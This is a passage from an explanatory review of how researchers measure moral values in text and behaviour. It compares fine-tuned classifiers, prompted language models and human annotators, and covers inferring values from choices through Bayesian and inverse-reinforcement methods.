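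This step changed the labels of about 2.5% of the test sentences. Macro-F1 rose only from 0.293 to 0.294, and Yeste and Rosso had chosen settings that would protect it. Coherence, a measure of how well the labels and errors fit the circle, improved from 0.563 to 0.548 (lower is better). When they shuffled the order of the values or replaced the circle with a record of which values occur together in the training data, the coherence score hardly changed.

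They take this as evidence that the true order of the values matters. The evidence is weaker than it looks because they calculated coherence from the same circle that guided the last step, so a method that follows Schwartz's order should do well on this measure. Better agreement with human annotators would have been stronger evidence, but using the circle didn't improve it. Building the circle into training didn't help either. The best version scored 0.296, and a version with a randomly ordered circle scored 0.295.

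### What a classifier may learn instead of values

A classifier learns whatever helps it predict the labels, which may not be moral content. In the data behind Mformer, annotators marked loyalty in 31% of tweets, 24% of news sentences and 11% of Reddit comments. A program that ranked texts only by source, with tweets first, then news, then Reddit, would therefore reach an AUC of about 0.60 for loyalty. It could identify the source from hashtags and sentence length. Scoring each source separately removes this advantage, and Mformer still reaches an AUC of at least 0.71 for every foundation on news, its weakest source.

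The same thing can happen with topics. If most tweets about a protest are labelled "fairness", a classifier may learn to associate the protest's name with that label. Researchers can avoid this by training on some topics and testing on another, as Liscio and colleagues did in 2022 with the seven topics of the Twitter corpus. A milder version of the problem occurs when a classifier recognises an article it has already seen. The 2024 ValueEval data prevent this by keeping all sentences from a document in the same split.

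Party is the most awkward case, because parties are often what researchers want to compare. Suppose annotators found authority mainly in one party's speeches. A classifier could then learn to treat that party's slogans as signs of authority, and a study that used it to compare parties would partly reproduce the pattern in the training data. Researchers can check for this by testing the classifier within each party and by hiding names and slogans to see whether the scores change. To handle quotations from opponents, classifiers need training data that record whose view a passage expresses. *Moral Framing in Politics (MFiP)* (Rehbein, Reinig and Ponzetto, 2025) provides a corpus of German parliamentary debates and models for detecting moral framing.

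Another test checks which words a prediction depends on. Fu and Rizoiu trained CHARM partly on passages that people had marked as the reason for a label. When they deleted the words that CHARM had picked out as evidence, its confidence fell by 0.25, compared with 0.04 for a version trained without the marked passages. CHARM's chosen words therefore affected its answers, and they overlapped well with the words people had marked. The test covers only tweets like those in CHARM's training data.

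Before using a classifier on a new source, researchers should test it on a small sample from that source labelled by hand. Fu and Rizoiu did this before applying CHARM to tweets about COVID-19. Three annotators labelled 100 tweets without seeing CHARM's predictions, and its AUC against their majority vote was 0.84. A hundred tweets are enough to reveal a classifier that fails badly, but they include too few examples of the rarer foundations to show how well it detects each of them.

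## Do large language models read moral values better than trained classifiers or people?

A large language model can label the moral values in a text from a plain-language description of the task, without labelled examples. Models prompted this way seem to miss fewer values than a typical human annotator, but they produce more false positives. Fine-tuned classifiers still outperform prompted models on texts like the classifiers' training data, but they lose much of that lead on unfamiliar texts. The comparison depends so much on whose labels count as correct that the same two researchers reached opposite conclusions in the same year.

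### The same model, two verdicts

In *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, Maciej Skorski and Alina Landowska tested five prompted models on the Twitter and Reddit corpora: GPT-4o mini (July 2024), Claude 3.5 Haiku (late 2024), Claude Sonnet 3.7 (February 2025), o4-mini (April 2025) and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025). They counted a value as present if any annotator had marked it. By that standard, the models missed most appeals to loyalty and sanctity. The paper's summary gives miss rates of 58–90%, although its detailed results include 54% for Claude Sonnet 4 on loyalty in Reddit comments. A fine-tuned DeBERTa did much better, with an average F1 across the five foundations of 0.74 on tweets, compared with 0.53 for Claude Sonnet 4.

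Later in 2025, Skorski and Landowska compared prompted Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) and Llama 4 Maverick (April 2025) with the people who had annotated the texts. They estimated the correct labels with a Dawid-Skene model, which weighs annotators by their reliability, and added the news corpus. On average, the models missed 19.4% of the values that were present, while the human annotators missed 52.7%. The models wrongly flagged a value in 16.1% of the texts where it was absent, compared with 10.1% for people. The models typically ranked in the top quarter of annotators by balanced accuracy.

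Claude Sonnet 4 took part in both studies, so its results show how much the verdict changed.

| Texts and foundation | Missed (any-yes rule) | Missed (Dawid-Skene) | Wrongly flagged (any-yes rule) | Wrongly flagged (Dawid-Skene) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, care | 32% | 5% | 19% | 15% |
| Reddit, loyalty | 54% | 9% | 10% | 20% |
| Reddit, sanctity | 70% | 8% | 6% | 10% |
| Twitter, care | 25% | 7% | 34% | 36% |
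| Twitter, loyalty | 68% | 20% | 8% | 19% |
| Twitter, sanctity | 65% | 8% | 10% | 12% |

The earlier example of three annotators and 1,000 texts shows how this can happen. A value was present in 100 of those texts, but the any-yes rule marked 216 as positive, 128 of them because of careless labels. Suppose a model flags 80% of the 100 texts that contain the value and 10% of the other 900. Its true miss rate is 20%. When it is scored against the any-yes labels, it flags 70 of the 88 correctly marked texts and 13 of the 128 wrongly marked ones, so it appears to miss 133 of 216, or 62%. In 115 of those apparent misses, the model was right and the label was wrong. Its false positive rate rises only from 10% to 11%.

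This explanation assumes that when only one annotator answers yes, that answer is usually a mistake. If it usually comes from a careful reader, the labels that require only one yes are closer to the truth, and the models do miss most appeals to sanctity. Dawid-Skene can't show which is true because it treats disagreement as error.

The any-yes rule also gave DeBERTa an advantage, because it had trained on any-yes labels and the prompted models hadn't. When Skorski and Landowska tried a longer prompt designed to make models find more, Claude Sonnet 3.7 missed 26% of loyalty in Reddit comments, down from 58%. But its false positive rate rose from 9% to 35% and its F1 fell from 0.38 to 0.32, so the labels were no better overall. The original misses were therefore partly due to a high threshold for labelling loyalty, rather than an inability to detect it.

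The two studies probably differed in more than their standard of truth. Claude Sonnet 4's false positive rate of 19.5% for loyalty on Reddit implies that it flagged at least 19.5% of all comments. Its results in the other study, under the any-yes rule, imply that it flagged only about 14%. A difference in the prompt or settings probably accounts for the higher share.

### Does the model help decide what is true?

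In the Dawid-Skene analysis, Skorski and Landowska included each language model as one more annotator. Its answers therefore helped determine the labels it was scored against, which can raise its score. In the three-annotator example, a text with one yes and two noes had a 0.24 probability of containing the value. Adding a model with the average error rates above raises that probability to 0.61 if the model answers yes and lowers it to 0.07 if it answers no. On texts that divide people in this way, the model's answer decides which label is more likely, and the model is scored as mostly correct either way.

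This advantage has limits. If all three people say no, a yes from the model raises the probability that the true label is yes to only about 0.08, so the model's label can't override theirs. The human annotators also helped determine the truth they were scored against. Each analysis included only one language model, so no other model's labels could support its labels.

The advantage is probably largest on news, where most passages had only one human annotator, so the model supplied about as much of the evidence for the estimated truth as people did. The three models also ranked highest on news, between the 75th and 98th percentiles on the five foundations, so those rankings are the least trustworthy. A fairer test would estimate the truth from human answers alone. Skorski and Landowska criticise an earlier study for leaving out each annotator in turn, which they consider statistically fragile.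 That objection is reasonable when one of three people is left out, but leaving out the language model would remove no human data.

They also asked an independent expert to judge posts in which the models had found much more moral content than people had. The expert sided with the models in most cases, which supports the idea that people overlook a lot of moral content. But the check covered only one kind of disagreement, and some of the published examples are unconvincing. Claude Sonnet 4 assigned all five moral foundations to a complaint about a therapist who had broken a confidence. It included sanctity on the grounds that confidentiality is sacred. It also labelled a comment about a stolen cat as authority because the writer recommended calling the police. Such labels can make a model look sensitive to moral content, but a researcher can learn little from them about what the writer values.

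The models did worse on the simpler question of whether a text contains any moral value. On tweets, they ranked between the 42nd and 54th percentiles of annotators. On Reddit, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick ranked at or near the bottom of a pool with six trained coders. A model that assigns five values to a complaint about a therapist is likely to assign at least one to a neutral remark, and so wrongly label it as moral.

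Evidence from another dataset is less favourable to the models. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) asked 1,079 Americans to rate how strongly posts from X expressed Schwartz's nineteen refined values. People agreed with each other only weakly across the 5,211 posts, and an off-the-shelf GPT model agreed with them even less. Both results can be right, because a model may match the combined judgement of several trained coders and still predict one ordinary reader's judgement badly.

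Training on individual readers works better for predicting how a particular person will read a text. Epstein and colleagues adjusted a fine-tuned model to each person using a small number of that person's ratings. The model's predictions then correlated with the person's other ratings 66% more strongly than other people's ratings did. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) found a similar benefit for moral foundations: a classifier with an added layer for each annotator was on average 10.2% more accurate at predicting individual labels than a standard fine-tuned BERT. The claim that a model reads moral values better than people is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whose reading the model is supposed to match.

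### How much of a classifier's lead survives on new texts

The comparison between DeBERTa and prompted models in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* also includes an out-of-domain test. Skorski and Landowska trained DeBERTa on Reddit comments and tested it on tweets, and vice versa. The table shows F1 averaged over the five foundations. (The paper's error rates for DeBERTa come from a different threshold than its precision and recall, so F1 can't be checked against them.)

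| System | Reddit comments | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, trained on the same corpus | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| DeBERTa, trained on the other corpus | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, simple prompt | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, longer prompt | 0.46 | 0.59 |

DeBERTa's lead over Claude Sonnet 4 shrinks from 0.13 to 0.03 on Reddit comments and from 0.20 to 0.06 on tweets. With the longer prompt, Claude Sonnet 3.7 almost matches DeBERTa on tweets. This test is still fairly easy for DeBERTa, because students labelled both corpora with similar instructions and the any-yes rule applied to both. DeBERTa would probably lose more on texts from a quite different source.

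Fu and Rizoiu tested a wider range of texts. They also compared CHARM and Mformer with two prompted models, GPT-4o mini with a prompt called MoVa and Qwen2.5 32B (September 2024) with a simple prompt. The table gives AUC, and the last column shows the best fine-tuned classifier.

| Test texts | GPT-4o mini (MoVa) | Qwen2.5 32B | Best fine-tuned classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
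| Reddit comments | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| News sentences | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Online debate arguments | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Everyday rules of thumb | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Rules of thumb about chatbot replies | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Psychologists' short scenarios | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Brazilian Instagram comments | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.82 |

The classifiers do much better on the first three rows, which are texts like their training data. On the other five, GPT-4o mini does about as well as the classifiers. It does best on the psychologists' scenarios, but each of those describes a clear violation of one moral foundation, and they have been public since 2015, so they may have been in its training data. The gap between the two prompted models is as large as the gap between prompting and fine-tuning, so these results don't support a single conclusion about prompted models.

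### Asking about all the values at once

The MoVa prompt comes from Chen and colleagues, who collected 16 datasets based on four theories: moral foundations, Schwartz's values, Curry's morality as cooperation, and the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten common moral rules, such as "do not deceive". Thirteen of the datasets are labelled texts and three are questionnaires.

Chen and colleagues' main finding is that a model's performance depends on how the request is structured. Earlier researchers had often asked about each value in a separate request. Chen and colleagues listed all the values and asked the model to mark each as relevant or not in a single answer. On Reddit comments, this raised GPT-4o mini's F1 from 0.21 to 0.43 for authority and from 0.14 to 0.38 for sanctity, with smaller gains for the other values.

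They suspected that a model does better when it can consider the values together, since some tend to occur in the same texts. To test this, they went back to asking about one foundation at a time, but told the model which of the other four it had already marked. F1 rose by 0.09 to 0.29, about as much as with the combined prompt, which supports their explanation. Adding definitions, worked examples, a request for reasons or a list of moral words did not significantly improve results further on moral foundations, although definitions seemed to help with Curry's less familiar categories.

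Fine-tuning the same model on 50 or 300 labelled examples often made it worse on unfamiliar texts, especially at finding loyalty and sanctity. With 30,000 examples it usually beat Mformer, but prompting without fine-tuning still gave the best result in 12 of 20 comparisons on new kinds of text. Prompting is also easier to extend to new values. Chen and colleagues added liberty by naming it in the prompt, and GPT-4o mini made only one mistake on liberty in the psychologists' scenarios.

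Asking about all the values at once doesn't always help. *EAVIT* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o (May 2024) on the arguments dataset, which has 20 categories based on Schwartz's values. F1 was 0.52 when the model judged all 20 together, 0.54 when it judged them one by one, and 0.58 when it reasoned step by step about each one. A fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 0.42, and the best system in the 2023 competition scored 0.56. Prompt length is one likely reason for the difference from MoVa. Full definitions of the 20 categories made the combined prompt about 2,400 tokens (words or parts of words) long, and Zhu and colleagues noticed that the model favoured values near the beginning and end of the list.

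Their own solution combines both kinds of system. A fine-tuned Llama 2 model (July 2023) labels each argument five times. Values it marks nearly every time count as present, and values it hardly ever marks count as absent. GPT-4o then decides only the uncertain ones, about three per argument, so its prompt needs to define only those. F1 rose to 0.69 and the prompts shrank to less than a fifth of their former length. Researchers who have labelled data to train a classifier therefore don't always have to choose between it and a prompted model.

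Chen and colleagues also applied their prompt to the questionnaires. It always detected the value an item was meant to measure, but it also detected at least one other value in 4 of the 30 moral foundations items and in 17 of 40 portraits from Schwartz's questionnaire. For example, it labelled a statement that laws should above all treat everyone fairly as both fairness and authority. Some of these extra labels may be false positives, but Schwartz's theory predicts others, because a portrait of a curious person expresses both self-direction and stimulation, which are neighbours on Schwartz's circle of values.

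### Context, size and newer models

Although a sentence often makes sense only with the text around it, Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, found that providing the whole text helped trained classifiers but not prompted models. They used news articles and party manifestos from the 2024 ValueEval data. They also tried adding definitions and advice on telling similar values apart, retrieving the two most relevant entries from a collection of 58. The table shows macro-F1 for the nineteen values.

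| Model | Sentence alone | Sentence and definitions | Whole document | Document and definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa base, fine-tuned (2021) | 0.260 | 0.273 | 0.285 | 0.314 |
| Gemma 3 12B (March 2025) | 0.198 | 0.219 | 0.181 | 0.202 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (September 2024) | 0.215 | 0.241 | 0.171 | 0.194 |
| Mistral Large 123B (July 2024) | 0.208 | 0.236 | 0.202 | 0.220 |

Mistral Large reached the best prompted score, 0.241, when it was given two sentences on either side plus definitions. DeBERTa scored 0.314 with under 200 million parameters, compared with Mistral Large's 123 billion. But DeBERTa had trained on nearly 45,000 sentences from the same collection, while the prompted models were given no labelled examples. Yeste and Rosso describe their prompted scores as a floor, since examples in the prompt or step-by-step reasoning might raise them.

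The definitions helped both kinds of model, but for different reasons. When Yeste and Rosso replaced the retrieved entries with random ones, Gemma lost most or all of the benefit, while DeBERTa kept nearly all of it (scoring 0.311 with random entries and 0.314 with retrieved ones). A prompted model needs the right definition for the sentence, whereas a classifier trained with definitions in its input seems to learn the whole scheme from them, regardless of which ones accompany a given sentence.

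Definitions can also mislead a classifier. In one article, a minister argued that the country needed immigration to maintain its standard of living. Given only that sentence, DeBERTa labelled it as caring for others. Given the article and a definition of societal security as well, it chose security, as the annotators had. But the same definition led it to label a later sentence as security too, which the annotators had marked only for following rules. Among the sentences whose labels changed when DeBERTa received definitions, 23% became completely correct, while 20% had been completely correct and no longer were.

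Newer models aren't reliably better at this task. On the news corpus, Skorski and Landowska also tested GPT-5 mini (August 2025), which had lower balanced accuracy than all three older models on every foundation. It is a small model, so this result is weak evidence about larger models in its family. None of these comparisons includes the leading commercial models of 2026, and the most recent models they include are open ones tested on Russian texts.

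### Which values models confuse

*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values. Each model ranked the three values it judged a text to express most clearly. Across all the models, the first choice was correct 68% of the time, and the correct value was among the top three 89% of the time. The best model, Gemma 4 26B (2026), got 86% right on its first choice.

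By comparison, two people labelling the same text chose the same value only 62% of the time. This doesn't show that Gemma reads values better than people, because two AI systems, ValueLlama and GPT-4.1 mini (April 2025), supplied the answers counted as correct. Chetvergov and colleagues started with about 70,000 texts, kept only those on which both systems agreed, and then chose the highest-scoring ones for each value. The test therefore consists of texts on which language models tend to agree. When people later checked the answers, at least one of two annotators chose the same value as the AI systems for 95% of the texts, and both did for 61%. On the texts that both annotators confirmed, the models' accuracy was only slightly higher, at 71%.

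About half of the errors involved neighbours on Schwartz's circle, twice as many as chance would produce. Many of them went mainly in one direction:

| Correct value | Model's answer | How often | Reverse error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |

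In the first kind of error, a model labels a demand on behalf of everyone (universalism) as kindness to particular people (benevolence). For example, it would label "Every child in this country deserves a warm classroom" as being about kindness to children. In the second kind, it labels the result of following a rule (safety) instead of respect for the rule. Models differed greatly in how often they made each error. Qwen2.5 Coder 14B (November 2024) labelled universalism as benevolence 80% of the time.

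Errors in one direction don't cancel out when someone adds up the labels. In this balanced set, 30% of the texts expressed openness to change, but the models' answers gave 35%. They also understated conservation by 3 percentage points. A profile built from hundreds of posts would therefore make people look somewhat more open to change than their posts show. The models were given only the names of the values, so adding definitions might reduce the errors.

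### When most flagged posts are wrong

When a value is rare, a false positive rate of 16% can make most of a model's flags wrong. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 posts appeal to sanctity and that a model has the average error rates from the Dawid-Skene analysis. It would correctly flag 80.6% of the 50, or about 40 posts, and wrongly flag 16.1% of the other 950, or about 153 posts. Of the roughly 193 flagged posts, 79% would be wrong. A researcher who relied on these labels would report that 19% of the posts appeal to sanctity, when the true figure is 5%.

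An annotator with average human error rates would flag about 120 of the posts, and 80% of those flags would also be wrong. The model's flags are at least as likely to be correct, and it finds 40 of the real cases, while the annotator would find 24.

If the error rates are known, simple arithmetic recovers the true share:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (1 − false negative rate − false positive rate)

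In this example, that is (0.193 − 0.161) / (1 − 0.194 − 0.161) = 0.032 / 0.645, or 5%. The result is sensitive to the false positive rate. If the real false positive rate on this collection were 12%, the same 193 flagged posts would mean that about 11% of posts appealed to sanctity. Error rates also vary a lot between sources. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged care in 15% of Reddit comments without it and 36% of tweets without it. The rates should therefore come from a hand-labelled sample of the same source. Even then, the correction gives only the total and doesn't identify which 40 of the 193 posts were flagged correctly.

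The average is too pessimistic for sanctity. The three models wrongly flagged between 2.4% and 12.2% of texts without it, depending on the model and the corpus. With DeepSeek-V3's error rates on news, a model would flag about 49 of the 1,000 posts, 23 of them wrongly, and miss nearly half of the 50 that express sanctity. With Claude Sonnet 4's error rates on tweets, it would find 46 of the 50 but wrongly flag 116 other posts.

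Chen and colleagues advise relying more on totals than on labels for individual texts, and they warn against using their tool to judge people by what they write. This advice is sound given these error rates, as long as researchers correct the totals first.

### Do models' own moral leanings distort their readings?

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked 21 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) to GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (both early 2025), to rate how wrong the behaviour was in 116 short scenarios. He compared their ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans. On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than the Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. The difference was largest for loyalty. For most companies, the larger and more capable models were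 further from the American average than the smaller ones.

Kirgis suggests that loyalty scenarios often set loyalty against honesty, which companies train models to value. A model that gives little weight to loyalty, for whatever reason, might also be less likely to detect it in a text, just as people who care about harm find comments somewhat more offensive.

If so, models should miss loyalty, authority and sanctity more often than care and fairness. The table shows Skorski and Landowska's results averaged over their three main models and three corpora.

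| Foundation | Missed by models | Missed by people | Wrongly flagged by models | Wrongly flagged by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 10% | 51% | 20% | 9% |
| Fairness | 22% | 46% | 18% | 11% |
| Loyalty | 18% | 53% | 19% | 10% |
| Authority | 20% | 55% | 18% | 12% |
| Sanctity | 25% | 59% | 7% | 8% |

The pattern only partly fits, because the models found care most easily and sanctity least easily but missed fairness more often than loyalty or authority. People also missed sanctity most, so it may just be hard to spot. Care may be easy to find because any mention of suffering can count. The results under the any-yes rule fit the idea better, since the models missed far more loyalty and sanctity than care, but those are also the labels most affected by how researchers combine the annotators' answers. The shift away from conservation in the Russian study is also in the expected direction,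 although the reference labels came from language models and could reflect the same leanings.

Research on how models work internally makes some distortion plausible. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 open models from the Llama 3.1 (2024), Qwen2.5 (2024), Qwen3 (2025) and Mistral 7B (2024) families. For each moral foundation, they took a model's average internal activity on scenarios about that foundation and subtracted its average on other scenarios. The difference gave a direction in the model's internal space. Measuring the model's activity along this direction as it processed Reddit comments separated the comments people had labelled with the foundation from the rest. When Yu and colleagues shifted a model's activity along the direction while it was answering, its own moral judgements changed too. Models therefore seem to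 rely on some of the same internal activity when recognising a foundation and when making their own moral judgements.

That doesn't prove that a model's opinions distort its labels. Researchers could test this with the same method by pushing a model towards loyalty, having it relabel a few thousand texts, and checking whether it finds more loyalty in them. If its labels hardly changed, they could worry less about the model's opinions and more about its definitions.

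## Can values be read from what people choose and do?

A choice, unlike a post or a speech, usually requires giving something up, and people make choices whether or not they write about their values. But one choice can come from many values, as in Schwartz's example of going to church. To infer values from behaviour, researchers either look for statistical links between everyday behaviour and questionnaire scores, or offer people carefully designed choices and work out which values would explain what they chose. The statistical links are weak. The designed choices give more precise answers, but these answers depend on assumptions about what people believed when they chose and what else they could have done.

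### A month of browsing

Kalimeri, Beiró and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Demographics, Moral Foundations, and Human Values from Digital Behaviours*, recruited 7,633 Americans around 2015. Everyone filled in questionnaires on the moral foundations and Schwartz's values, and let the researchers record a month of either web browsing on a computer (5,008 people) or browsing and app use on a phone (2,625 people). To protect privacy, the researchers stored only website names, so they could not tell, for example, which Wikipedia article a person had read.

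For each value, the researchers split people at the median into a high half and a low half. They then trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to tell the halves apart, and tested it on people who were not in the training data. The table shows the best AUC from any type of data, where 0.5 is random guessing. Picking the best of several results inflates all the figures slightly.

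| Moral foundation | AUC | Schwartz value | AUC | Demographic trait | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 0.67 | Universalism | 0.62 | Gender | 0.90 |
| Authority | 0.66 | Tradition | 0.60 | Ethnicity | 0.74 |
| Loyalty | 0.63 | Hedonism | 0.60 | Being a parent | 0.72 |
| Care | 0.62 | Achievement | 0.59 | Age group | 0.71 |
| Fairness | 0.58 | Conformity | 0.59 | Marital status | 0.67 |
| | | Power | 0.58 | Wealth | 0.66 |
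| | | Security | 0.58 | Smoking | 0.64 |
| | | Stimulation | 0.58 | Exercise | 0.63 |
| | | Self-direction | 0.57 | Weight issues | 0.62 |
| | | Benevolence | 0.56 | Income | 0.60 |

If the program's scores follow bell curves, these figures mean it would put 54 to 62 of every 100 people in the correct half for a value, compared with about 82 of every 100 for gender. Telling Democrats from Republicans was also easier (0.70) than predicting any moral foundation.

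Much of the program's accuracy could come from guessing people's age, religion or politics, which are linked to values, rather than from detecting the values themselves. Using a Bible app was a sign of high purity, and visiting the Huffington Post was a sign of low authority. Using Snapchat pointed towards openness to change and away from conservation, but Snapchat was most popular among people aged 18 to 24. A prediction from age, religion and politics alone would show how much the browsing data add, but the study's main results don't include one.

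Kalimeri and colleagues' test on the heaviest internet users suggests that recording people for longer would not help much, although the researchers expect it would. Accuracy improved little once the program had data on about 40 of the sites a person visited. Knowing which pages people read would probably help more, but it would intrude more on their privacy.

### Working backwards from a choice

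A link between having a Bible app and valuing purity doesn't explain why anyone installed the app. In inverse inference, researchers start with an explanation of how people choose, then look for the values that would make the observed choices most likely.

In the usual version, people add up the weighted features of each option, as in the clinic example. The features might be what the option costs the chooser and what it gives someone else. For a choice between options A and B, the weighted difference is

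*D* = *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*d*ₘ

where *d*ᵢ is how much more of feature *i* option A has than option B, and *w*ᵢ is the person's weight on that feature. The probability of choosing A rises with *D*:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*D*/τ))

The temperature τ measures how random the person's choices are. With τ = 1, the person chooses A 50% of the time when *D* is 0, 73% when it is 1, and 88% when it is 2.

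Suppose Nadia can give up 1 point so that a colleague gains 3, and she does so in 8 choices out of 10. If she gives her own points a weight of 1 and the colleague's points a weight of *w*, then *D* = −1 + 3*w*. With τ = 1, a probability of 80% requires *D* to be ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, so *w* is (1.39 + 1) / 3, or about 0.8.

This estimate is uncertain because Nadia made only ten choices, which are statistically compatible with any weight from about 0.3 to 1.6. It also depends on the temperature. If she chooses less randomly, with τ = 0.5, the same eight gifts imply a weight of 0.56.

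Bayes' rule keeps track of this uncertainty by giving a probability to every possible weight:

P(*w* | choices) ∝ P(choices | *w*) × P(*w*)

P(*w*) is how likely the weight seemed beforehand, and P(choices | *w*) is how likely someone with that weight would be to make those choices. Suppose an observer initially thinks Nadia is equally likely to have a weight of 0.8 or 0. A person with a weight of 0.8 gives 80% of the time, and a person with a weight of 0 gives 27% of the time. A single gift raises the probability of the higher weight from 50% to 75%. After eight gifts and two refusals, it is above 99%.

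### The same choices, different values

If Nadia expects the colleague to return the favour later, and the return is worth 1.5 points to her, the weighted difference becomes −1 + 1.5 + 3*w*, and the same eight gifts imply a weight of only about 0.3. Her gifts could therefore come from caring a lot and expecting nothing back, or from caring a little and expecting a return. Both explanations make her choices equally likely, so an observer using Bayes' rule will end up favouring whichever seemed more plausible at the start.

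More choices of the same kind may not help. If Nadia always expects to get back half of what her colleague gains, the two explanations make the same prediction however large the gift. When the colleague stands to gain 6 points, for example, *D* is −1 + 0.8 × 6 under one explanation and −1 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 6 under the other, and both equal 3.8.

Changing what Nadia expects would help. If she could give anonymously, so that nobody could repay her, a weight of 0.8 predicts that she would still give 80% of the time, and a weight of 0.3 predicts about 48%. An observer could also ask her why she gives, though people's stated reasons have their own problems. If an agent acting for her inferred a weight of 0.8 when the true weight was 0.3, it would give too much of her money to strangers who will never repay her.

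### Generosity, guilt and envy

A gift can have several motives, even when the giver expects nothing in return. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, point out that when someone divides a fixed sum, giving more to the other person also narrows the gap between them. A generous person and a person who dislikes inequality may therefore do the same thing. A better test gives someone 3 points either way and lets them decide whether the other player gets 3 or 5. The generous person chooses 5 and the person who dislikes inequality chooses 3.

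Stanley and colleagues created many such choices by drawing payoffs at random from 1 to 5. They compared 526 equations for how people might value the outcomes. The best equation had separate weights for one's own payoff, the other person's payoff, being behind (envy) and being ahead (guilt), plus three numbers for how sharply people react to larger amounts. Their model starts with a probability for each combination of weights and updates it by Bayes' rule after every choice.

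The researchers first tested a simpler version on 945 pairs of simulated players. After 24 rounds, the model's estimates of the choosers' generosity correlated at 0.89 with the values the researchers had set. The correlation was about 0.94 for the most consistent choosers and 0.82 for the most erratic. This shows that the method works when choices follow the equation exactly, but it doesn't show whether real people choose that way.

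The next study tested whether people form graded impressions of others or sort them into types such as "selfish" and "generous". Eighty-three students watched four programmed characters make choices and then predicted what each would do next. One character always aimed for the larger total, one only for its own gain, one to come out ahead, and one to lose. The graded model fitted the students' predictions better than any of more than 15,000 models with a few fixed types. On average, it gave the students' actual predictions a probability of about 65%, compared with about 53% for the best model with types (geometric means calculated from the reported fit). So people seem to make inferences of roughly this kind about each other, although the comparison doesn't show how often those inferences are right.

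Finally, 73 students played each other, taking turns to choose and to predict the other player's choices. Most of them gave some weight to the other player's points but about nine times as much to their own. They also disliked being ahead more than being behind, the reverse of what earlier research had found. Asking for predictions as well as choices was useful because it measured what students expected of others separately from what they wanted.

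It doesn't fully solve Nadia's problem. A player could not repay a gift within a round, but the same players met again and swapped roles, so a student might have been generous in the hope of getting something back later. Stanley and colleagues told players how likely they were to meet again, but left how this affected cooperation to future research. The weight on other people's points may therefore partly reflect an expected return.

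### Eight answers and a group average

A student in that experiment gave about 120 responses. An agent meeting someone new may see only a handful, so researchers often supplement them with what they know about other people. The best-known example uses the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. A session has 13 dilemmas, such as whether to hit three elderly pedestrians crossing on a red signal or swerve and kill a child and two adults in the car.

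*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) describes each outcome by 18 features, such as how many of the people are old, female or doctors. Its model gives each visitor a weight for each feature and uses the logistic formula to calculate the probability of swerving. Thirteen yes-or-no answers are too few to estimate 18 weights, so the model assumes that a person's weights vary around the average of their group. It also learns which weights go together. For instance, someone who gives high priority to saving babies probably does the same for pregnant women.

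Suppose that people in Ravi's country give saving children an average weight of 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.5, while Ravi's own eight answers suggest a weight of −0.2, with a standard error of 1.0. The model in effect averages the two figures, dividing each by the square of its uncertainty:

(1.0/0.25 − 0.2/1) / (1/0.25 + 1/1) = 3.8/5 = 0.76

Four-fifths of the estimate comes from Ravi's country and one-fifth from his own answers. If he had given 80 answers that pointed the same way, the estimate would fall to about 0.14, because they would count for more.

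Kim and colleagues tested the model by fitting it to eight of each person's answers and predicting the other five. In samples of 4 to 128 people, the model predicted better than versions without individual weights or without a group average. Its accuracy rose as the sample grew. A version that treated everyone separately didn't improve with more people, since it learned nothing about one person from another.

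This is good evidence that borrowing from other people helps, but not that those people should be grouped by nationality or culture. In this test, Kim and colleagues treated each random sample of visitors as one group. They also estimated average weights for 99 people from Denmark, but didn't check whether knowing that someone is Danish improves predictions.

They also found that 1,727 American visitors took longer over dilemmas where the model's predicted chance of swerving was near 50%. They see this as a sign that the model captures how people weigh the options. That may be right, but dilemmas with many characters on both sides also take longer to read.

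### Sharing onions

In the Moral Machine, people make one decision at a time, but much behaviour is a series of small actions whose purpose becomes clear only at the end. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that explains such behaviour by giving every situation a number. The program starts with a candidate function, calculates how someone would act to maximise total reward under it, compares that with what people did, and adjusts the function until the two are similar.

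Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* to test whether an agent could learn a cultural group's values by watching its members. They recruited 190 White and 110 Latino Americans to play a cooking game for a minute at a time. Each player made onion soup on one side of a kitchen, while a computer-controlled cook on the other side had to walk much further for onions. The player could put an onion on a counter between them, which helped the other cook but left less time for the player's own soup.

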